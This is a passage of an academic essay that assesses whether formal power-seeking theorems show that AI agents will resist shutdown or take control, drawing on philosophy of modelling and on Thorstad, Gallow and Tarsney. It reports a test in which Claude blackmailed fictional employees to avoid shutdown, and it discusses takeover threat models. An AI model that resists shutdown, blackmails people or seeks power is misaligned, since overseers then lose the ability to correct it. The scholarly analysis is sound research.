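A model can be useful even if it provides no evidence about any actual system. It can show that something is possible, or make a vague idea precise enough to argue about. Some critics think the power-seeking theorems do only this. They can accept the proofs and still object to basing a forecast on them. Philosophers of science have asked what a model is still useful for if nobody can justify the step from model to forecast.

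### Learning from unrealistic models

In 2000 the economist Robert Sugden asked how models as unrealistic as George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (bad used cars) could teach us anything. Suppose that the quality q of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a car is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer. Every car could then be sold at a price that suits both sides, but only the owners know how good their cars are. At a price p between 0 and 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth 0.75p to a buyer. That is always less than the price, so nobody buys. Sugden's other example was Thomas Schelling's checkerboard city, where residents of two groups move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The city can become sharply segregated even if everyone would be happy in a mixed neighbourhood.

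Neither model leads to a clearly testable hypothesis. Sugden answered that they describe credible worlds, which could be real in the way the events of a realistic novel could be, and that we reason from them to our own world much as we reason from one city to another. He also warned that theory becomes a game when theorists work entirely in the world of models, as happened with chess, which was once a model of warfare and now refers to nothing outside itself.

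The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff gave a more restrictive account in 2009. It concerns minimal models, which need not resemble the real world or obey any accepted regularity. On his account, we learn from such a model if analysing it gives us good reason to change our confidence in a hypothesis about the world. If we find the model credible, we should treat what happens in it as a relevant possibility, and this can count against hypotheses about what is necessary or impossible. For example, someone might have believed that a city becomes segregated only if many of its residents want segregation. Schelling's model counts against that belief, but it doesn't show how any particular city became segregated.

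Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealised, serve to give individual scientists understanding. Some are embedded in a well-confirmed theory, as a model of one planet orbiting the sun is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. Under certain conditions, these help us understand how something actually happens. Autonomous toy models are not embedded in such a theory, and some are best read as showing only how something could happen. The power-seeking theorems look more like autonomous models, such as Schelling's model of segregation. The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which belong to a developed theory of optimal behaviour, but nobody has confirmed that theory as an account of how trained systems come to have goals.

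On this view, we can still learn from the theorems. If LeCun and Zador meant that a machine would avoid shutdown only if someone gave it a drive to survive, the theorems refute them. In the hub example, no goal rewards survival for its own sake, yet 18 of the 24 arrangements of rewards lead the agent to avoid the off switch. The theorems also clarify the concept of power. The action that leads to more power isn't always the one that most goals favour, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in their appendix. This was easy to overlook before they defined POWER.

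But a possibility claim needs only one example. A single goal in a six-state environment would have been enough to refute the claim about survival drives, and people had described such goals informally for years. The theorems add that most reward functions are of this kind, but this is evidence about AI systems only if a count of reward functions is evidence about the goals those systems will have, and on the illustrative view nobody has shown that it is.

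### Thorstad's four claims

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asked how much the theorems contribute to the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of that argument, the first premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The other premises are that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will scale until all humanity is disempowered, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports two of these premises, because if power is useful for nearly any goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives no reason to seek power, and agents with the wrong goals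 will probably seek it.

Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence combines the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals with the inference that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad distinguishes these two claims from the claim about catastrophe, and all three from a claim about shutdown.

| Claim | Content | How far the 2021 theorems reach |
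|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations | They prove a version for keeping options open, in environments with the right structure |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power | They support a version for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, if agents choose optimally and the count of goals reflects the goals that agents have |
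| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Those agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity | They do not address it |
| Shutdown Avoidance | Agents already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity will be likely to resist shutdown | They support it only indirectly, since they cover most goals in each orbit without singling out the dangerous ones |

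Carlsmith's argument depends on the third claim. Hardly anyone tries to take over the world, and Thorstad points out that this is partly because people expect to fail and partly because most of us find ruling it rather unappealing.

The charge of premise shifting is that the theorems prove something other than the premise in dispute. Thorstad thinks the most natural use of the shutdown result is to answer people who say we could simply switch a dangerous system off. That answer matters only if the system is already trying to disempower us, so it comes after Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in the argument and can't support it. This reading is a little narrow, because the theorems do not assume that the agent has a dangerous goal, and an agent with a harmless goal that resists its operators would already be a serious problem. If an agent's best outcome involves ruling the world, shutdown is not its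 best outcome, so Shutdown Avoidance hardly needs a theorem in that case. The theorems add the possibility that agents with ordinary goals would resist too, but such resistance falls well short of catastrophe.

Thorstad considers how the results might be extended to catastrophe. An agent might need as many resources as possible to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But an agent that wants to keep its options open may want other things more, and Gallow has argued that disempowering humanity could remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The extension would work if the agent thought it had to disempower everyone to avoid being switched off, but this is a further assumption about its situation.

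The other way relies on the word "power". An agent can seek power in the theorems' sense in order to help humanity or save the whales, so power-seeking by agents need not mean that people lose power. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. It could dominate us by holding illegitimate power over us, incapacitate us so that we can't build flourishing lives, or disenfranchise us by removing our influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Thorstad observes that the theorems imply none of these. They even allow an agent to seek power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best.

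Turner and colleagues can reply that they disclaimed the strong conclusion and offered the claim about resources only as a conjecture. Premise shifting is therefore mostly a fault in how people cite the theorems, but it also appears in a passage of the paper that Thorstad quotes, where Turner and colleagues write that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Their corollary is about optimal policies for most reward functions in a model where shutdown is one state among many. The quoted sentence omits these conditions, which a reader outside the field would need.

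Thorstad makes the same criticism of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model. Thorstad notes that it is unsurprising for an agent to strip a region it doesn't care about, just as someone who doesn't care what happens to coffee beans will grind them every morning. It is also not alarming in itself for an agent to take resources from a region it does care about, since nearly everyone sometimes moves resources from one place to another, and often they should. To support the argument about catastrophe, the model would have to show that a superintelligent agent is likely to encounter a trade that would disempower humanity and to judge it worth making. The theorems establish when an agent with given utilities would make such a trade, but not whether any real agent will have utilities like that.

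### Wise fools and amoral agents

Several earlier writers had complained that arguments about dangerous AI describe a system clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to see why it shouldn't. Thorstad calls this the wise fool problem and argues that the theorems have it too. They model agents with tools from simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists use to describe much of animal cognition but only part of human cognition. A machine that could outwit us would presumably reason and plan in much richer ways. Developers train many real systems by reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that the simple models fit those systems, because a system that gets high rewards on varied tasks may need a complicated internal structure.

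This objection is weaker than it looks when applied to the theorems themselves. An MDP describes which outcomes are available and how good they are to the agent, not how the agent thinks, so an optimal policy may be the product of any amount of reflection. If an agent has subtle reasons to accept shutdown, the model represents them as a high reward for the shutdown state. Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem covers agents that choose in many different ways, so the result doesn't need a simple learner either.

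The objection is stronger when applied to what agents value. In the 2021 model, rewards attach to states, so a reward function can't assign different rewards to a world in which people gave up control willingly and one in which the agent tricked them, unless the modeller represents them as separate states. People care a great deal about such differences. Adding states can capture them, but it may destroy the symmetry between options on which the proofs depend. A defender of the theorems would then have to show that the symmetry survives in the richer model.

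Thorstad uses the objection against the resource model as well. Moral philosophers and decision theorists have long studied trades that sacrifice some people for a greater total good, and they have proposed many ways to block the worst of them, such as forbidding certain acts, giving priority to the worst off, or limiting how much any outcome can be worth. A superintelligent agent could presumably use any of these. Thorstad also suggests a simple rule in which the agent multiplies an act's utility by the estimated probability that people would judge the act morally non-catastrophic.

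In the Bit Universe, the rule would work as follows. If the agent gives each 1 in the human region a weight of 0.1, leaving the region alone is worth 2.4 and burning it is worth 4, so the agent burns it. Suppose the agent estimates a 5% chance that people would find the burning non-catastrophic and is certain that they would accept being left alone. Multiplying each value by its probability reduces burning to 0.2 and keeps leaving the region alone at 2.4, so the agent leaves it alone. The rule needs a utility scale without negative values, because multiplying a large negative number by 0.05 makes a terrible act look better. A larger difficulty is that nobody can write a rule directly into a trained network, as a modeller can with a utility function. Thorstad is right that the resource model gives no reason to think such safeguards would fail, but it also gives no reason to think that developers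 could install them.

The amorality objection is that the theorems' conclusions may apply only to agents with little moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad has good evidence of moral understanding, since language models reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. Motivation is harder to establish, because the argument about power-seeking concerns what a system would do, and a good answer to a hypothetical question shows only that it knows what people consider wrong.

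Thorstad allows that AI systems may have imperfect values, but argues that only extreme misalignment would lead to catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but no cause for concern. A catastrophic system might count human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so highly that feasible amounts of it outweigh the disempowerment, which he calls rapid swamping. The familiar examples of training gone wrong are much milder. In one, an agent rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

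This objection is compatible with the theorems, which do not assume that agents are amoral. A moral reward function belongs to an orbit like any other reward function, and the theorem concerns the whole orbit. The objection is that the moral members may be much more likely than the rest. That leads to questions Thorstad raises in other objections, about whether permuted values could easily have come about and what designers would do to prevent them. The objection is also incomplete, because moral motivation gives an agent a reason not to disempower humanity but may also give it a reason to keep running, if it expects to do a lot of good.

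### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* denies Goal Realization, which seems to be the safest of the four claims because more resources seem useful for almost anything. The paper criticizes Bostrom's informal argument that nearly any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. That argument depends on what "promotes" means, because an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals.

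The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose an academic called Artie has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, a 10% chance of publishing sporadically, and a 2% chance of not publishing at all. The chance of tenure is 95% if Artie publishes regularly, 75% if Artie publishes sporadically, and 0.1% if Artie publishes nothing. Before Artie decides, the chance of tenure is therefore 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91%. If that is the baseline, publishing sporadically works against tenure, although it is much better than publishing nothing. Other baselines, such as what would happen if Artie did nothing, have similar problems.

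Sharadin's solution is to treat promotion as a comparison between two actions. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons then become comparative too, which makes Bostrom's conclusion much less alarming. For example, almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but this doesn't give us a reason to avoid him, because he will seldom face that choice.

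In the same way, nearly any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but it will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin argues against the more worrying claim that nearly any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and having a million would make it harder for someone to belong to the middle class if that were their goal.

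Sharadin finds no more support for Bostrom in the other main account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to count all the sand on a beach, each grain counted improves the fit, but owning more energy or money doesn't, unless the goal includes owning them.

Bostrom's examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources are always useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this, and that having resources is different from trying to get them. An attempt to acquire extreme resources can fail in ways that leave the agent worse off than a modest attempt would. The power-seeking theorems share this weakness with Bostrom's argument, because gaining options does the agent no lasting harm in any of their models.

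Sharadin cites the theorems only in passing, and they already meet the demand for a comparison. The optimality theorem compares one action with another, and the shutdown result compares shutdown with other outcomes. But comparing shutdown with other outcomes is more like comparing extreme resources with none than comparing extreme resources with moderate ones. When the choice is between many options and a few, it matters how demanding the goal is.

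In a simple example, an agent that doesn't discount the future has two plans. A modest plan leads to either of two end states, and an ambitious plan leads to any of four others. Each goal counts some of the six end states as success and the rest as failure. The table shows how many goals favour each plan.

| End states that count as success | Possible goals | Only the ambitious plan can succeed | Only the modest plan can succeed | Either plan can succeed |
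|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each row is an orbit, and in each the ambitious plan is better for at least as many goals as the modest plan, as the theorem requires. Yet the proportion of goals for which the ambitious plan is better falls from two thirds to zero as the goals get easier. "Most goals, ties aside" can therefore be true even when the two plans are equally good for most goals. A defender can reply that a maximiser would use spare resources to make success slightly more certain, so exact ties would be rare. If so, the advantage is tiny, and even a small drawback or risk in getting the resources could outweigh it. This objection counts against the theorems as evidence, because the statement they prove omits the number of ties and the size of the advantage.

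### Amodei on incentives and proof

People who build AI systems and take the danger seriously also make this kind of criticism. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI, in January 2026. In it, he rejects the idea that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He also rejects the opposite idea, that AI systems can't become dangerous because developers train them to do as people ask.

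The usual argument that AI will inevitably seek power, as Amodei presents it, starts from training in many different environments. Gaining power helps with many of the tasks, so the system learns either to want power or to reason in a way that predictably leads to seeking it. It then treats the real world as one more task. Amodei objects that people who argue this way mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. In his experience, clean stories about AI often turn out to be wrong, and it is especially hard to predict from first principles how a system will generalise across millions of environments.

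He thinks one hidden assumption is that an AI system pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal and cares only about consequences. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated than this, and that they acquire many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing on which developers first train them. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it creates a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, instead of giving it only a goal and leaving it to work out the method.

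The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei doesn't engage with the pessimists' actual arguments. This objection has some force on the question of a single goal. A reward function can include a hundred different things, and an agent that wants all of them may find power as useful as an agent that wants only one. Having many motives reduces the danger only if some of them count against taking power, or if the system doesn't choose actions for their consequences.

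Amodei doesn't mention the theorems in his discussion of this risk, and his criticism of vagueness doesn't apply to them. Turner and colleagues state the assumptions he calls hidden, including a fixed reward function and an agent that maximises it. But his criticism does apply to anyone who cites the theorems as proof of the argument about training, since the 2021 model doesn't include training.

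Amodei still describes AI misalignment as "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". Developers can't fully predict or control what their models become. Some of the models' strange behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game that it wins by eliminating everyone else. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for killing animals. This possibility suggests that moral motivation is a less reliable safeguard than the amorality objection implies. A model might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without calculating that power would be useful.

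Amodei supports this with experiments. When Anthropic told Claude in a test that it was about to be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from other companies often did the same. He also doubts that well-behaved systems could always restrain the others, because companies train their models in similar ways and the methods could fail in all of them at once. None of these scenarios requires that most goals favour power. If he is right, rejecting the theorems as evidence should do little to reassure anyone about AI.

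### The case for formal claims

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has defended proving such theorems even if they show much less than people want. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the earlier results to trained agents under what they call simplifying assumptions. Turner, whose work they built on, objected online that the assumptions were already known to fit some trained systems badly. Krakovna agreed that a central assumption was strong and might not hold, and said that the work was not meant to cover language models. But she argued that one can at least tell when a formal claim is wrong, whereas it is hard to say what would count against an argument that uses undefined terms such as "motivations".

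The history of the theorems gives her view considerable support. Thorstad could show exactly where the shutdown result falls short of implying catastrophe because Turner and colleagues had stated exactly what they proved. A general remark that intelligent agents like to stay alive would have been harder to examine in this way. Formal statements also let Turner and Tadepalli discover that optimality was unnecessary.

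Turner replied to Krakovna that predictions are what we need to check, and that an informal idea can also produce a checkable prediction. This seems right, and it limits her defence. A proof exposes mistakes in the reasoning from assumptions to conclusion, but not a mistaken belief that the assumptions describe a real system. A theory can become more rigorous for years without anyone testing that belief. Sugden's remark about chess applies to this danger.

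Another reply to the critics is that a theorem can raise the probability we should assign to a catastrophe without showing that one will happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone assigns a 40% probability to the premise that misaligned systems will seek power, and a 10% probability to the other premises of Carlsmith's argument all being true if that one is. If a theorem raises their first estimate to 50%, the probability of catastrophe rises from 4% to 5%. Thorstad concludes only that the theorems provide no "strong direct support" for the argument, which is compatible with a change of this size.

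How much someone should change their estimate depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought that a machine without a survival instinct would have no reason to avoid shutdown has learned that this is false, and should revise the 40% upwards. Someone who had long accepted Omohundro's informal argument should hardly change their estimate, because they already believed that most goals would give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown.

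## The view that the theorems support only conditional predictions

An intermediate position holds that the theorems are more than illustrations but don't forecast what real AI systems will do. On this view, an idealised model can reveal a tendency that also operates in the real world, where other influences may outweigh it. Gravity, for example, pulls on an aeroplane throughout its flight, so we can't predict from gravity alone that the aeroplane will fall, or conclude that gravity is absent because it stays up. Similarly, the theorems might support the prediction that an agent will take an option that gives it more control if it doesn't have to give up anything it cares about. How useful this prediction is depends on how often that condition holds and what happens when it nearly holds.

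### Capacities in models and in the world

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long argued that science studies such tendencies, which she calls capacities. In *A Case Study in Realism*, she describes a capacity as a causal power that a system has because of some property or state, and that the property carries from one kind of situation to another. She borrows a contrasting case from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Tests on a flat, dry road could establish exactly how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, but the relation would stop holding as soon as some part of the engine changed. The sun's mass, however, gives it the same pull on the earth whatever other planets are present, so an astronomer can work out that pull for the two bodies alone and then add the pulls of the other planets.

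A model can isolate a capacity much as an experiment does. Galileo rolled balls down a plane he had made as smooth as possible. Removing friction lets the cause under study act alone. Cartwright (2007) argues in *The vanity of rigour in economics* that it is unfair to criticise economic models for this kind of unrealism.

Other unrealistic assumptions are more harmful, as Cartwright (2009) explains in *If No Capacities Then No Credible Worlds*. The laws of motion and gravitation imply, with few further assumptions, that a small body will move around a large one in an ellipse. Christopher Pissarides's model of how people lose skills while unemployed, and how this leads to more unemployment later, depends on detailed assumptions about the structure of the economy. These assumptions do more than remove other causes. Nothing follows without them, and the result may change if they are replaced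 with different ones. Cartwright calls such results overconstrained.

The power-seeking theorems contain assumptions of both kinds. Leaving out the cost of gaining options is like leaving out friction, because the cost is a separate influence that a modeller can add back later. But a modeller can't remove the list of outcomes to see what the agent does without one, and the result depends on what the list contains. In the hub example, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the arrangements because it counts as one outcome against three. If the agent could choose among four ways of being shut down, and cared which of them happened, shutdown would be best in four sevenths.

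The 2009 paper is also a reply to Sugden's account of credible worlds. Cartwright argues that induction from such a world to our own also relies on capacities. People apply Schelling's checkerboard to real cities by carrying over the contribution that mild preferences make to segregation, without expecting a city to match the board. This assumes that such preferences contribute in a similar way in both places. The model can measure the contribution, but evidence that it is stable has to come from elsewhere. Sugden also infers causes from effects we already see, which yields an explanation. Predicting what an AI system will do requires reasoning from causes to effects, and Cartwright thinks this takes more information.

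A capacity sometimes has no visible effect until the circumstances are right. Cartwright's example is John Stuart Mill's reply to people who said that women lacked independence of mind. Mill argued that if women seldom displayed it, this reflected how society had treated them, not what they were capable of. The same reasoning can make a claim about a capacity hard to refute. If an AI system doesn't seek power, a defender of the theorems can always say that something outweighed the tendency. To be testable, the claim has to imply how behaviour would change with the circumstances. It does so for an agent that maximises expected utility and has fixed goals, because reducing an option's drawbacks can never make such an agent less inclined to take it.

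Prediction also requires a rule for combining tendencies. Forces add up as vectors, and an expected utility maximiser adds up benefits and harms, weighted by their probabilities. Cartwright presents Mill as a forerunner of her view, but Schmidt-Petri argues that Mill spoke of tendencies only in the relatively rare cases where causes combine in this mechanical way. Nobody has shown that the motives of a trained network combine by such a simple rule.

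### Extrapolating to a target

The philosopher Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* is about how to justify inferences from a model to its target. Social scientists call this the problem of external validity, as Russo (2009) notes in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments that takes the same approach, describes two difficulties. The model and target usually differ in ways that matter, and we usually know little about the target. If we knew enough about the target to be sure the model fitted, we would hardly need the model. The paper argues that appealing to capacities doesn't adequately address either difficulty.

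Steel proposes comparative process tracing, which means learning the mechanism in the model and then comparing it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. For example, the mould toxin aflatoxin causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. To find out which animal is the better guide to humans, toxicologists only needed to compare how the three species process the toxin. They found that mice are unusually good at making it harmless, so rats are the better model on this question.

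An AI system that sought power for instrumental reasons would have to acquire goals in training, notice that some action would give it more control, compare the benefits with the drawbacks, and act on the comparison. The theorems are about the comparison. They take the goals as given, and the optimal agents in the 2021 version already know what every action leads to. So the model leaves out most of the stages where a real system is most likely to differ from it. A researcher who followed Steel's method would study those stages in actual systems and spend less time making the theorems more general.

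### What random desires favour

Two philosophers have asked what the tendency is before asking how strong it is. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time he values more and he would probably fail. Some people have objected that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. He replies that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so the objection is already a claim about the agent's desires.

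Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function D that assigns a number D(W) to every world W, where a world is a way everything could turn out. He calls desires randomly sampled if we expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well on average, our uncertainty about each number is symmetric around that average, and learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

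It follows that the agent is as likely to prefer one action as another, for any two actions. An action is the agent's favourite only if the agent prefers it to every alternative. Since the agent prefers it to any given alternative with a probability of only a half, no action in a one-off decision has a better than even chance of being the favourite. Gallow also proves that each of n actions is chosen with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three actions. This lower limit applies to what Gallow calls grand-world decisions, in which the agent can care about which action it takes as well as what results, so no two actions can lead to the same world.

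Within these limits he finds three biases. The agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action A is the sum of P(W)·D(W) over all worlds, where P(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A. If each D(W) follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility has standard deviation

σ · √(ΣP(W)²).

If each world's utility is drawn independently with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ when its result is certain and about 0.71σ when it leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. Averaging over several worlds makes extreme values rarer, and the agent's favourite action usually has an extremely high value. If the agent has one action with a certain result and two with 50/50 results, it chooses the certain one about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%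 of the time.

The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and choose between prizes a and b, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It will keep its desires unless it prefers "change and get a" to both "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". If the values it assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

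Finally, the agent is biased towards actions that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent is offered a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first has a 1/10 chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10. Gallow shows that the bias exists both for agents that commit to a complete plan and for agents that decide at each step while predicting their later choices, although its size may differ between the two.

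### Why Gallow doesn't call this power-seeking

The bias towards later choices closely resembles Turner and colleagues' result. Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power, and his main example is a game of Russian roulette. At each stage, the agent can stop and be certain to live, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying and, if it survives, choose again. With at most ten rounds there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by playing. If every plan is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it plays the first round ten times out of eleven, even though playing all ten rounds leaves it only a 16% chance of survival. An action can therefore allow many later choices even when the agent is unlikely to live to make them.

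He also doubts that the biases point towards getting rid of people. A world without people might be more predictable, but an attempt to remove them would depend on their reactions, which are hard to predict. Other agents also tend to force decisions on us, so a world without them might contain fewer choices. And an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely, just as someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but is very unlikely to say either.

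Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the result. Cartwright's essay *Models* compares models to parables, which usually need an interpretation from outside, unlike fables, which generally include their moral. The mathematical result is that the agent prefers actions with more choices after them. Describing this as seeking power is an interpretation, and the roulette example shows that it doesn't always fit.

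Critics of Gallow object that the decisions he models contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving technology. His result that any two actions are equally likely to be preferred extends to complete plans, but we can infer little from it about which first step the agent will take. In the game with ten prizes, any two plans are equally likely to be preferred, but nine of the ten begin by waiting. If most good plans begin with acquiring resources, most agents will acquire resources. Gallow has replied that his results hold for every decision an agent could face, and that he doesn't know which of the biases would outweigh the others in a more realistic decision.

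The objection is stronger when resources make later actions more effective without making them more numerous. Suppose an agent can turn a dial to −1 or +1, or else acquire equipment that lets it turn the dial to −10 or +10. It will have two choices either way. If its desires for the four settings are independent, it is as likely to acquire the equipment as not. But if it is equally likely to want the dial as high as possible or as low as possible, it will always acquire the equipment. These desires meet all of Gallow's conditions except independence, which fails because an agent that prefers +1 to −1 will also prefer +10 to +1. Independence is a strange condition to impose on worlds that differ only by degree. The example shows that Gallow's negative conclusion about resources depends on how he defines random desires. It doesn't show that resources are attractive in general, since an agent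 that wants the dial as near to zero as possible will never acquire the equipment.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defines power more broadly, to include making outcomes more probable as well as having more outcomes to choose from. The agent moves through a decision tree, where it chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, which may be to pick at random, and so leads to a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent's power at a point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it can still bring about from there.

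Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has a utility function drawn at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of outcomes must not change the probability of a utility function. Every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability. And the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero, because such an agent would have no goals. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. A tendency counts as convergent only if it appears under every distribution that meets these conditions.

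There are four ways in which one set of lotteries can be larger than another, and Tarsney proves a proposition about each.

| Notion of power | The more powerful option offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the other offers, and more | Chooses it more often than not, but not always |
| Interiority | Every lottery that the other offers, with room to move away from each in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
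| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Chooses it at least as often as the other |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to move in every direction | Chooses it more often than not, but not always |

The simplest case is when one option includes everything the other offers. Suppose that one option leads only to outcome A, and the other lets the agent choose between A and B. Agents that prefer B take the wider option. Agents that prefer A can get it either way, so they pick at random. If half the agents prefer A and half prefer B, the wider option is chosen three times out of four.

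To illustrate interiority, suppose that the narrow option gives three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each, while the wide one lets the agent raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other two at 1/4. Every agent that prefers some of the outcomes to others does better with the wide option, because it can shift probability towards what it likes best. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power may increase an agent's power in roughly this way.

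Relabelling brings in cases where the options lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the guarantee. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so the lower branch contains a relabelled copy of the upper lottery and one other lottery. But the third outcome always has probability 1/6, so the choice depends only on which of the other two the agent prefers. Agents that prefer the first go up, agents that prefer the second go down, and neither preference is more likely.

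These results cover some familiar cases. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so only one lottery remains. If the agent could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as destruction. Similarly, free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different verdicts partly because they describe outcomes differently. Inclusion requires that two options can lead to the same outcome, which is impossible in Gallow's grand-world decisions because the choice itself is part of the outcome. Of Tarsney's four relations, only permuted inclusion can then hold between two options, and it has the weakest guarantee. Tarsney discusses a related case, an agent with an aversion to seeking power, and accepts that we could then never be certain what the agent would do. But Tarsney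 thinks the claims about what an agent is more likely to do may still hold, because if we know nothing about its basic preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power.

### Why no complete ranking works

In most real choices, each option makes some things possible and rules out others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking of options, such as one given by a numerical measure of power, is a reliable guide to what a random agent will choose.

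In this example, three outcomes are possible and an agent has two options. The first lets it remove any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. The table shows the highest expected utility that three agents can get from each option.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove one | Boost one |
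|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 0, 1/3, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent with utilities 0, 1 and 1 can guarantee itself a good outcome by removing the one bad outcome. The agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 does better by boosting the only outcome it wants. If nearly all agents are of the first kind, removing is almost certain to be the more popular choice, and if nearly all are of the second kind, boosting is. Both distributions can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, so whichever option a ranking puts first, most agents choose the other under some permissible distribution.

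One measure Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. By this measure, removing scores about 0.69 and boosting 0.65. The ranking is reasonable as an account of power, but it gives the wrong prediction for any agent that wants just one thing.

The theory makes a prediction about this choice only if we add an assumption about how utilities are distributed. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the agent prefers to remove an outcome whenever the middle one is worth more than 1/3. When all three utilities are independent and uniform, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the worst and the best, so two thirds of agents choose to remove an outcome. This calculation doesn't show whether such assumptions fit the goals of trained systems.

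### When one agent could control nearly everything

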